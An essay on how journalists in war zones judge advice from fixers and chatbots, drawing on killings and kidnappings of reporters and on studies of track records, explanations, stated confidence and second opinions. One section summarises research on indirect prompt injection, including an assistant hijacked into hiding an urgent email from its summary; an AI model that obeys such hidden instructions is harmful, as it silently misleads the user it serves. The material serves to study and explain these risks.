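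The physical evidence makes an ordinary robbery doubtful. The attackers took the video equipment but left backpacks and cans of petrol, which is valuable there. Lewis Mudge of Human Rights Watch, who had travelled the road many times, told The Daily Beast that he couldn't think of any crime on it in the last few years. But this doesn't prove that anyone ordered the attack, or who did. By 2023 the official investigations had stalled, according to CPJ's *Mercenary leader’s death sparks hope for new leads*. Romanovsky had died that January, and the driver had disappeared after being abducted in Cameroon in 2021, a Dossier Center representative told CPJ.

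### Checks that would have cost little

Whoever killed the three men, they had no good reason to trust Martin. They could have tested his story in several ways, mostly before they left Moscow:

- They could have asked the UN mission about him. TsUR's editor told The Daily Beast that the outlet had been talking to UN representatives for months about Russian fighters, so it had people to ask. After the killings, the mission's spokesman told CPJ that he knew of no Martin.
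- They could have insisted on one full name and looked it up. A man whose friend of ten years keeps changing his surname already needs explaining.
- They could have asked Martin to find a better connection and call them once. An impostor might have found a Dutchman to play the part, but that would have taken more effort than typing.
- They could have asked for a photograph taken that day in Bambari.
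- They could have asked other journalists who had worked in the country whether they had hired him, without letting Romanovsky choose whom they asked.
- When nobody met them at the airport, they could have stayed in Bangui until they found a fixer there in some other way.

The simplest precaution would have been not to ask Romanovsky, Prigozhin's employee, for a fixer. Even if Martin had been genuine, Romanovsky would still have known about the film weeks before the journalists left.

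An imperfect check can still help. Suppose every honest fixer would pass it and half of the controlled ones would fail. In the earlier example, passing would cut the chance that the fixer is controlled from 2% to about 1%. The risk after a reassurance would then fall from 3% to 1.8%, back under the correspondent's limit. But the answer has to come from someone the suspect can't influence. Romanovsky's praise of Martin and Martin's own messages may have looked like two sources, though one person could have written both.

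These checks might not have saved the journalists, for two reasons. Asking around can expose a secret trip, which may explain why a team would avoid it, though this team had already told Romanovsky about its trip. Discovering that Martin was invented also might not have stopped a plot. The Dossier Center's representative told CPJ that preparations for the killings began once the journalists had applied for and received their visas. But if the journalists had learned in Moscow that their fixer didn't exist, they would have had a strong reason to cancel.

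The Moscow Times' *Russia Holds Funerals for Journalists Killed in Central African Republic* (2018) reports Khodorkovsky's view that the men were experienced war correspondents who made their own decisions about security. Dzhemal had covered wars in Chechnya, Syria and Libya. He could use that experience to judge danger on a battlefield, but not to find out who was typing Martin's messages.

### Olivier Dubois and the invitation

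Most of those checks would not have helped Olivier Dubois, a French journalist who had worked in Mali since 2015. According to CPJ (2021), his fixer was a nurse he had known for many years. In April 2021 Dubois flew to the northern town of Gao to interview Abdallah Ag Albakaye, a commander in JNIM, a branch of al-Qaeda. The fixer, known publicly as Souleymane, had helped arrange the meeting and came from an area where Albakaye operated. Daniel and Hauchard (2021) report in *Sahel* that Souleymane said he had walked with Dubois to a street and watched him get into a car with several men. JNIM held Dubois for 711 days.

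Two years later French media revealed that Souleymane had told the French army about the interview. According to a joint investigation reported by allAfrica, judicial documents show that the army planned to follow the commander from the meeting back to his base, but dropped the plan at the last minute. The investigation found that the army didn't do enough to prevent the kidnapping. The army's own inquiry found no personal fault, but conceded that the army had not considered the sensitivity of the subject enough to try to dissuade Dubois. Arnaud Froger of Reporters Without Borders accused the army of using a journalist as a "Trojan horse" without his knowledge, but added that Dubois knew the project was extremely risky.

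The French army presumably didn't want JNIM to kidnap a French citizen, but it put finding the commander ahead of Dubois's safety. The third premise should therefore cover anyone who would endanger the correspondent to get something else, as well as people who wish her harm. A fixer who secretly informs an army endangers his client even if he likes her, because an armed group that finds out may treat them both as spies.

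It is still unclear how JNIM came to seize Dubois. In *A French journalist recounts 711 days of captivity* (Pronczuk, 2025), he said he had trusted his fixer too much and ignored warning signs. "I think it was a betrayal," he said, but he didn't know the motive and had not spoken to Souleymane since being released.

Dubois had relied on a letter of invitation that promised his safe return. Shortly before Dubois was released, Albakaye came to see him and said he had never sent the letter or received any of Dubois's messages. Dubois described the meeting to Prévost in *Hostage, witnesses, journalist*. If Albakaye was telling the truth, somebody forged the letter. The forger could have been Souleymane, or a go-between who deceived both Souleymane and Dubois. But Albakaye belonged to the group that had kidnapped Dubois, so he had a reason to deny breaking his word. If he did send the letter,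 Souleymane may have mistakenly believed him. The known facts are consistent with a fixer who was mistaken, deceived or controlled.

Dubois could not easily have checked the letter without another route to the commander, but he had advice from people who didn't depend on Souleymane. The newspaper Libération had refused the interview as too dangerous, and a diplomatic source said that a letter sent the day before the kidnapping had formally advised him against the trip. These warnings were about this meeting, so they deserved more weight than a general alert about Mali.

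### An adviser known only through text

A chatbot resembles Martin in that the traveller knows it only through text. If she asks about a road, she gets a fluent answer and perhaps some links, but she can't see everything that shaped the answer.

Unlike Martin, a chatbot from a known developer can be traced to the company that made it. Outside researchers can test the same model, and a court can summon the company. A criminal would find it far harder to take over such a service than to pose as a Dutchman by phone. The traveller loses this advantage if she uses an unknown app or a link from a stranger.

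But the developer's name identifies only where the model came from. When the chatbot searches the web, it also uses pages written by strangers, who may have planted false information for it to find. If it repeats that information, it is like a fixer who has been deceived. Some pages also contain hidden instructions meant for AI systems, and a chatbot that follows them is briefly under someone else's control.

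NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. Ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining the ability to search the web, changes that also made them more useful. In January 2026 the figure for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

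NewsGuard asks only about topics on which false claims are circulating, so these figures don't mean that a quarter or a third of all answers are false. Some of the claims may also have spread without anyone planting them to fool chatbots. But after its June 2025 test, NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots performed poorly during fast-moving events, when false claims spread before accurate reports appeared. This is worrying for travellers, who are most likely to ask about a road just after something has happened on it.

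Avoiding chatbots may not help her. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than search engines did. NPR counted a search as a failure only when the relevant links on the first page offered nothing but false information, so one accurate link was enough to pass, even if few people would have clicked on it. A search does at least show who published each page before anyone reads its claims.

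### Hidden instructions and defences

In a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to take control of 13 AI models by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and other material that the models read while doing a task (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the model did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

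About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction made it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A similar instruction might make a summary of news about a road omit yesterday's attack, and the traveller would take the omission as a sign that the road was safe.

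Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for this kind of attack, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't. But a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Successes also came at a steady rate throughout the competition. The figures are only a rough guide for travellers, because developers have since released newer models and none of the scenarios tested advice about physical danger.

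Defences help, but none is reliable. Developers train models to resist hidden instructions, filter their inputs and outputs, and limit what the systems around them allow them to do. The seventeenfold gap between the most and least resistant models suggests that some of these defences work. Capability and resistance were only weakly related, so choosing the most capable model is not enough. Dziemian and colleagues also cite research in which attackers got past defences that had been reported to stop every attack. Users could in principle inspect the record of what an AI system did, but such records are usually too long and complex to check.

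Another defence is to limit what the adviser reads. JESS, the safety chatbot for journalists, draws on a fixed set of documents, so a stranger can't mislead it by publishing a web page. But such a chatbot is more often out of date. It can't report that a bridge closed this morning, whereas one that searches the web might.

In the competition, the AI system took the harmful action itself. A traveller who only wants advice still has to get into the car, which gives her a chance to check the advice first. She can open the page behind a reassurance and see who published it and when. If the chatbot calls a road safe only when web search is on, the pages to check are the ones it found. If it names no source for today's conditions, she can ask someone who drove the road that morning.

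Martin could read the journalists' messages and reply, but someone who wanted to lure a particular correspondent through a public chatbot would have to guess what she would ask and which pages the chatbot would find. She is more likely to be misled by a falsehood aimed at a wider audience, such as an army's claim that it has secured a town where fighting continues.

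## What a track record shows

A correspondent usually can't see whether her fixer knows the road, says what he believes and is free of anyone else's control. The fourth premise in the argument for deferring to him is that she has grounds for believing these three things. Often she relies mainly on his record. He has taken other reporters to dangerous places, and they came home. Similarly, people trust chatbots because earlier answers seemed right.

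### David Rohde and the commander

In November 2008 David Rohde, a New York Times reporter, was finishing the research for a book on Afghanistan and wanted the Taliban's side. In Kabul he met Tahir Luddin, an Afghan journalist known for arranging interviews with the Taliban. Luddin made inquiries and told him that a commander called Abu Tayyeb would see him the next day. Rohde recounts in *7 Months, 10 Days in Captivity* that Luddin had already interviewed Abu Tayyeb with two other foreign journalists. Luddin said that he trusted the commander, who belonged to a moderate faction, and that the danger would be the drive, but he added that "nothing is 100 percent."

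Rohde accepted, then asked two colleagues what they thought. Carlotta Gall, the Times bureau chief in Kabul, said she had never felt the need to meet the Taliban in person and preferred to phone them. She advised him to take a driver as a lookout and to leave within an hour. The other, a French journalist, had interviewed Abu Tayyeb twice with Luddin and had once spent two days filming his men. She pointed out that Rohde was more vulnerable as an American, but thought that Abu Tayyeb wanted publicity and wouldn't kidnap him. Abu Tayyeb had also given an interview to Greek media, according to Siswoyo (2018), *Reporter David Rohde speaks about his escape from the Taliban*, so at least three meetings had ended safely.

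The route looked safe too. The meeting place was in a populated area an hour from Kabul by paved road, near an American military base. Criminal gangs had carried out most of the kidnappings around the capital, so Rohde hid his face behind a scarf to keep them from noticing he was a foreigner. If they attacked anyway, he expected Abu Tayyeb's men to rescue him, because Afghan custom obliges a host to protect a guest. He texted Gall the commander's phone number and told her to call it if she didn't hear from him.

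On November 10 nobody was waiting at the meeting place. Luddin phoned Abu Tayyeb, who told them to keep driving, and moments later gunmen seized the car. Their leader, who hid his face and called himself Atiqullah, was Abu Tayyeb. Luddin and the driver, Asad Mangal, had known this since the first day, but Abu Tayyeb had threatened to behead them if they told Rohde, according to The Week's *The last word*. He and his allies held the three men for seven months and ten days, mostly in Pakistan, until Rohde and Luddin escaped down a wall with a rope. Mangal got away several weeks later.

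Rohde's precautions were sensible against thieves but useless against the commander, since the number he had left for emergencies was the kidnapper's. Luddin had also misjudged Abu Tayyeb's faction. Abu Tayyeb worked with the Haqqanis, who led one of the most hard-line groups in the Taliban. Rohde told Siswoyo that he didn't blame his Afghan colleagues at all, and he has said that he himself went to the interview "too quickly" (Harvard Gazette, *Inside a kidnapping*, 2010).

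### What three safe meetings prove

Rohde has called the trip a calculated risk, because the commander "hadn't kidnapped these other journalists", according to KAXE's *Journalist Who Escaped The Taliban Is Trying To Evacuate Family Of Man*. The calculation can be done, at least roughly. Suppose that every meeting carries the same risk *p* and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that three in a row end safely is then (1 − *p*)³. If the risk were 63%, that chance would still be about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, statisticians reject only the risks that would make the record less likely than 5%, so three safe meetings rule out nothing below 63%. For *n* safe meetings:

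$$\text{highest risk not ruled out} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Safe meetings in a row | Highest risk not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 149 | 2% |

A correspondent who won't accept a risk above 2% would need 149 safe meetings before the record alone could satisfy her.

This doesn't mean that Rohde's risk was anywhere near 63%. He had other reasons to think it lower, such as the commander's apparent wish for publicity, but the record added little to them. If the true risk was 2% per meeting, three safe meetings would happen 94% of the time, and if it was 20%, they would happen 51% of the time. The record therefore less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower figure, so someone who began unsure between the two should have stayed fairly unsure.

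The French journalist's opinion was also weaker support than it seemed. She had met Abu Tayyeb with Luddin, so what Rohde heard from her and from Luddin was partly based on the same meetings.

Even this calculation overstates the value of the record, because it holds only if the next meeting is like the earlier ones. The earlier guests were European. No American appears in any account of those meetings, and an American might bring a larger ransom. A commander can also change his mind, or treat two visitors well to attract a third. Rohde's account doesn't show that Abu Tayyeb planned this, but the earlier meetings would have looked just as safe if he had.

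Worse, Abu Tayyeb's record covered only how he treated journalists. In June 2008, less than five months before the interview, his fighters ambushed an American convoy and killed three soldiers and their Afghan interpreter, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former Taliban Commander Sentenced To 42 Years In Prison For Hostage Taking*. In June 2026 a New York court sentenced the commander, whose real name is Haji Najibullah, to 42 years in prison. *Ex-Taliban commander gets 42 years in prison in killings of US soldiers*, from AP, reports that Rohde told the court he would not have arranged the interview if he had known about the soldiers. Killing soldiers in a war is different from kidnapping a reporter, and everyone involved knew that Abu Tayyeb was a fighter. But the ambush was evidence about his attitude to Americans that three friendly meetings with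 Europeans couldn't provide.

Rohde's own past misled him in a similar way. Bosnian Serb authorities had arrested him in 1995 and let him go after ten days. When the gunmen drove him into the desert, he thought this might end as peacefully.

### When experience makes a fixer reliable

Someone can do a job for twenty years without getting better at it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this problem from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree, but in 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

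- The environment is regular enough to give reliable signs of what is coming.
- The expert has had the chance to learn those signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock-pickers fail the first condition because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price, so experience makes them more confident but no more accurate.

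A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because skill improves the odds in both but doesn't guarantee any single result. So people can in principle be skilled at judging danger in a war, and one disaster doesn't prove that a fixer lacks that skill.

They also point out that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Luddin was known for getting interviews with the Taliban, a skill clients could easily verify by seeing whether the commander turned up. His reputation for access was no evidence that he could also tell when a commander would turn on his guests.

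Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, asked what happens when feedback is misleading. His example was a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms appeared. The doctor felt each patient's tongue and then predicted the disease, and he was always right because his unwashed hands were spreading it. Hogarth called this a "wicked" learning environment, as opposed to a "kind" one, where feedback is plentiful, accurate and clearly tied to the judgement it tests.

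Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the cases from which a person learned with the cases to which they now apply the lesson. They call the environment kind if the two sets match, apart from random noise, and wicked if some cases are systematically missing from the first set or conditions have changed since. In a wicked environment, more experience of the same sort may not help.

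A fixer's experience of danger has several such gaps. When he turns the car round, he seldom finds out what was ahead. If robbers once stopped him on a road, he may avoid it for years and never discover that it has become safe, which Hogarth and colleagues call the "hot stove" effect. The fixers whose misjudgements were worst may also be dead or out of work, so some of those still for hire have merely been lucky, and may sincerely believe that they have a feel for danger.

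Neither Hogarth nor Kahneman and Klein studied fixers, but their conditions suggest which of a fixer's judgements deserve the most trust:

| What the fixer judges | Are there reliable signs? | Does he learn if he was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a crowd is turning hostile | Often, in noise, movement and who is leaving | Within minutes, if he stays |
| Whether a checkpoint is routine | Often, in uniforms, accents and how the men treat other cars | Within minutes, if he drives up to it |
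| Whether a commander will keep his word | Few, and the commander can fake them | Once per meeting, over very few meetings |
| Whether gunmen will ambush a road today | Few, because the gunmen hide them | Rarely, and he may not survive a mistake |

A fixer who works in a city at war may pass through hundreds of checkpoints a year. At each one he judges the danger from the men's faces and learns almost at once whether he was right, so he should get good at it. But the feedback is incomplete, because he learns nothing about the checkpoints he avoids.

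Ambushes are different because the attackers try to make everything look normal. Residents do sometimes notice that a road is oddly empty, and a fixer may be right to turn back when it is. But if he has driven it fifty times without an ambush, he knows how it looks on a normal day and has never seen there what he is supposed to detect. His calm on such a road shows only that today looks normal to him. His client should still leave when the same fixer says he dislikes the look of a crowd.

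### Whether people learn from an adviser's mistakes

A client also has to learn from experience how good her adviser is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can do this with a language model. In four experiments, participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions had two possible answers each and were hard enough that people got about half of them right. One was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, scaled down to the same size, is smoother.

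Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, which established the model's track record, a "helpful" model argued for the right answer every time, an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer every time, and a "mixed" one for the right answer twice. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

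The third experiment, with 420 American undergraduates, was the hardest test. The last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model argued that they were wrong. For comparison, some participants got no conversation, only a one-line message naming an answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer for the model's false one:

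| | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people clearly learned which model to trust. Without feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them, while one that had always been right persuaded 38%. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

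The 67% figure shows that a good record can mislead. These people had seen the model be right four times, so they followed it when it was wrong, even though they had been nearly certain of a different answer. They had learned from the feedback how often the model was right, but not how to tell when it was wrong.

The models were even more persuasive when people were unsure to begin with, as a newcomer would be. The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 undergraduates, ended with the question each participant had been least confident about. With feedback, 95% of participants accepted the helpful model's answer, 80% the mixed model's and 61% the unhelpful model's. Without feedback, about 90% accepted the answer from each model. So even people who knew the model had just been wrong four times in a row mostly accepted its fifth answer when they had no firm view of their own.

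In the third experiment's early conversations, false arguments persuaded participants without feedback less often than true ones did (48% against 81%). Yet even after resisting a false claim, these participants trusted the model just as much on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A traveller who notices that a chatbot has put a hotel in the wrong street may likewise correct the address and still believe what it tells her about the road.

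The fourth experiment compared a newer language model with human advisers. The participants were 386 American adults, some of whom played the adviser, and everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. The model was already ahead in the first conversation, before either had a record. A helpful record greatly increased the model's success on the final question (90%, against 55% after a mixed record) but barely changed the human's (51% against 45%).

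This doesn't show that travellers would trust a chatbot over a fixer. The human advisers were ordinary participants who knew no more about physics than the people they advised, and in about half of their conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. A fixer, by contrast, knows things his client doesn't. Even so, a traveller might well believe a chatbot that gives fluent explanations over a fixer who has better information but speaks poor English.

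The experiments have other limits. Participants risked neither money nor their lives on their answers, and might have been more careful if they had. They had five short conversations in one sitting, whereas people use chatbots for years. The models also gave false information on instruction, and unintended errors may be easier or harder to resist. On the other hand, participants were warned that the adviser might be wrong, and many travellers will not remember such a warning.

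Correspondents get some feedback from whether they return safely, but it is much less informative than the feedback in these experiments. In a place where 2% of trips end badly, an adviser who knows nothing and calls every trip safe has a 55% chance of a perfect record after 30 trips. If a client took 30 trips that the 80% adviser from the earlier example had called safe, the chance would be 86%. Thirty safe returns are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the good adviser as with the useless one. The client would learn more from noticing that the useless adviser has never told her to stay at home.

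### Reputations and tests in advance

One reply is that a correspondent doesn't have to rely only on her own few trips, because journalists recommend fixers to each other and a fixer's reputation combines many people's experience. If 50 reporters had each made three safe trips with him, the 150 trips would be just enough to rule out a risk above 2%. Reporters also hear about bad experiences quickly, so if a busy fixer has worked for ten years and nobody has a story about him leading a client into trouble, that is some evidence in his favor.

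Researchers in Klein's tradition also usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, but they want evidence that the colleagues' opinion reflects success at the task. A fixer's reputation may reflect success at something else. Reporters praise a fixer who got them an interview, and if he took a foolish risk to get it but nothing went wrong, they may never learn of it. Four colleagues who recommend him may all be repeating a story about one trip. His best work may be talking clients out of going, but those clients have no trip to tell their colleagues about.

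Before relying on a recommendation, a correspondent can ask how many trips it is based on, when they took place, and whether the clients shared her nationality and were working on similar stories. Rohde had much of this information. His French colleague told him that his nationality made a difference, but he went because the rest of the record was reassuring.

AI systems have an advantage over fixers because researchers can test the systems in advance on thousands of cases. Researchers can include as many dangerous trips as they like, so they don't have to wait for rare disasters. They can also count false reassurances and false warnings separately, and ask the same question as a nervous traveller and as an eager one. If a model reassured travellers about 3,000 trips, with a realistic mix of dangerous and safe ones, and none ended badly, the same formula would rule out a risk above about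 0.1%.

That figure would hold only for trips like those in the test. Kahneman and Klein list conditions for relying on an algorithm in place of human judgement, including a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. A test of medical images can meet these conditions, but they would be hard to meet in a test of advice about roads in a war, since nobody records most trips and last year's roads are a poor guide to this year's. An average score can also hide large differences between topics, as with the model that scored almost perfectly on African politics and very poorly on African statistics.

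A developer may also replace the model after the test. Jones and colleagues switched to GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, down from 40% with GPT-4.5. But when arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, up from 66%. A user who had learned how far to trust the old model would have had to learn again with the new one, and might not have noticed the change. Fixers also move away or lose contacts, but a client can usually see when this happens.

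Where the signs of danger are weak, a simple statistical rule may do better than either adviser. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Formulas do better mainly because they weigh weak signs the same way every time. But a formula may work less well for roads than for diseases, because gunmen can change their plans if they learn which roads count as safe.

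A correspondent with a few days to spare can build a better record of her own by testing her adviser on small things. Each morning she can ask the fixer or the chatbot whether the market will open, whether soldiers will want to see a permit, or whether the drive will take more than two hours, and write down the answers. If she picks 20 questions that a guess would get right half the time, an adviser who was only guessing would get 16 or more right less than 1% of the time. Twenty safe trips would be much weaker evidence. If 2% of trips end badly, an adviser who knew nothing would have a two-in-three chance of a perfect record after 20 trips.

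A good score would show that the adviser knows how the district works from day to day, and a bad one would be a reason to find someone else. But even a good score would not show that he can foresee an ambush, so for that risk the correspondent would still have to rely mainly on what is known about recent attacks.

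## Reasons, stated confidence and second opinions

An adviser's record shows how often he has been right, but a correspondent about to travel wants to know whether he is right this time. She can ask her fixer why he thinks the road is safe and how sure he is, and she can ask somebody else. The answers may help her tell his good advice from his bad, or they may just make her agree with him more, whether he is right or wrong.

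### Asking for reasons

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested reasons written by a language model. They asked 320 people to predict from a short profile either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Each person made 20 predictions with help from GPT-4o, an older model that was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the model's answer, while others also read a reason for it, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

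The reasons made no measurable difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral reason than when it gave none, but much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive reasons raised agreement less than the neutral ones, perhaps because people found them overdone. The participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right, so they had a better chance than most travellers to learn how far to trust the reasons.

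Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, got a slightly better result. They asked 240 participants to judge whether a used car's asking price was reasonable, using photographs, the car's specifications and advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. When the advice came with reasons, people followed 74.6% of the right advice, up from 69.9% without reasons. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, down from 40.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. So the reasons improved decisions, but apparently by making people agree more with an adviser that was usually right.

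Marusich and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, which also found that explanations often didn't help any more than the AI's answer alone. This is probably because most explanations describe how the adviser reached the answer and give the client nothing new to check. In the used-car experiment, for example, the reasons gave participants no new evidence about the car.

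There are exceptions. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival in which explanations did improve people's decisions. This may be because a picker who reads about a mushroom's gills can look at them. Mishra and colleagues cite another experiment, in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

A correspondent should therefore ask for reasons she can check. If the fixer says lorries have been arriving from the north since dawn, she can walk to the lorry park and ask a driver. If he says he knows these people, she has learned only that he is confident. If a chatbot tells her the road is safe, she can ask it for the best case that the road is dangerous. The experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that a language model can argue for a false answer well enough to talk people out of a correct one. If the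 two cases sound equally convincing, she should give little weight to how convincing either of them is.

### Asking how sure the adviser is

People tend to think language models are more accurate than the models' own confidence supports. Steyvers and colleagues studied this gap in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, people who read a model's explanation overestimated how likely its answer was to be right. The wording of an explanation gives readers little help in judging the answer, because a model can write an equally persuasive explanation whether or not it has good grounds for the answer.

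Stated confidence is useful if it varies with the danger. In the earlier example, where 20% of trips end badly, the 80% adviser reassures on 680 of every 1,000 trips, and 40 of those end badly. Suppose that he calls himself certain about 400 of the 680 and fairly sure about the rest:

| What he says | Trips | End badly | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certain" | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| "Fairly sure" | 280 | 36 | about 13% |
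| All reassurances | 680 | 40 | 5.9% |

A correspondent who won't accept more than about a 2% risk can now make 400 trips that she would otherwise have to refuse. If the fixer said he was certain about all 680, that wouldn't help her choose between two roads. Neither would giving every reassurance a 5.9% chance of being wrong, although that figure would be correct on average.

There is better evidence for stating confidence than for giving reasons. Marusich and several of the same colleagues found in 2024 that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. Mishra and colleagues cite other experiments in which people were better at telling right advice from wrong after learning how likely it was to be correct. But the researchers in those experiments could calculate the uncertainty from many similar cases. A chatbot's estimate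 that a road is 95% safe may not be based on any comparable cases.

Doubt expressed in words can also help. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance on AI. But if a chatbot opens every answer with such a phrase, the traveller will trust it less even when it is right.

A fixer may say he is certain because he wants the work, or hedge because he is polite. The correspondent can get around both habits by asking him to rank the week's drives from least to most worrying. He can't give the same answer for all of them, so he has to reveal which ones he doubts. If she already tests him with small questions each morning, she can also record how sure he says he is of each answer. If he is right no more often when he says he is certain, she has good reason to ignore his claims of certainty.

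### When two advisers count as one

A second adviser can greatly reduce the risk. If 200 of 1,000 trips would end badly, the 80% adviser wrongly reassures on 40 of them. An equally accurate second adviser, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would wrongly reassure on only 8 of those 40. Both would reassure on 512 of the 800 safe trips. So 8 of the 520 trips that both approve would end badly, a risk of about 1.5%, which is below the correspondent's limit.

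If the second adviser simply repeats the first, the risk stays at 5.9%. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of trips on which the second adviser repeats the first without judging for himself. With *b*, *w* and *r* as before:

$$\text{risk after two reassurances} = \frac{b(1-w)\,m}{b(1-w)\,m + (1-b)\,r\,s}$$

where *m* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *w*) is the chance that he repeats or matches a wrong reassurance, and *s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r* is the chance that he does so for a right one.

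| How often the second adviser only repeats the first | Risk after two reassurances |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.5% |
| 10% of trips | 2.1% |
| 25% of trips | 2.9% |
| 50% of trips | 4.0% |
| Always | 5.9% |

Even one repetition in ten is enough to push the risk back over her limit.

Two advisers who have never spoken can also make the same mistakes, because some dangers leave no sign that either could notice. Suppose that on 20 of the 200 dangerous trips the gunmen hide so well that every resident would call the road safe. If each adviser still misses 40 dangerous trips in total, and their other mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 22 of the same trips. When both call the road safe, the risk is then about 4.2%. Asking more residents won't uncover those 20 ambushes, though a soldier who has intercepted the gunmen's radio might know about them.

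The gain also depends on her staying at home when the advisers disagree. If one of these two reassures her and the other warns her, their opinions cancel out, and the risk returns to the base rate of 20%.

Several chatbots may count as one opinion for the same reasons. Two apps with different names may use the same model, and different models have learned from much of the same text. If they search the web, they may also find the same article about the road. If that article is wrong, a traveller who consults four chatbots may get the same mistake four times in different words. Asking one chatbot four times is worse, because the answers also share that model's own errors.

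Fixers share sources too. Three fixers in Kabul may all phone the same provincial journalist or read his message in the same WhatsApp group. A correspondent can find this out by asking each fixer for his source. She should ask the second fixer before mentioning what the first one said, or he may agree out of courtesy. A lorry driver and a nurse at the district hospital are more likely to have separate information than two fixers at the same hotel.

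### How people respond to agreement

Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment tested whether people notice when agreement between an AI's judgements doesn't indicate that its advice is correct. GPT-5.1 judged each price once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. Half of the participants saw only the combined advice, while the rest also saw the two partial judgements. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial judgements agreed.

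People treated it as confirmation anyway. The table covers the cars on which the two judgements agreed:

| | Agreement hidden | Agreement visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |

When the two judgements disagreed, people rejected about 46% of the wrong advice whether or not they could see the disagreement.

Both partial judgements came from the same model, so they could share its errors. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that people treat agreement between dependent sources as independent support even after being told not to. Their own participants had little chance to learn otherwise, because nobody told them which of their judgements were right. The image judgements, which usually favoured the seller's price, may also have made disagreement look unimportant.

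Tsuchiya and Baba tested advisers that did differ. They gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 cases each. One group predicted people's incomes, another whether defendants would reoffend, and a third whether someone on a speed date would want a second meeting. The AIs were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and each was right on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o wrote the reasons given with their advice.

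In two of the three tasks, people did better with advice from three AIs than from one. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dates rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs helped no more than three. The AIs were decision trees that had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, so the extra two could have helped. When five AIs split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate.

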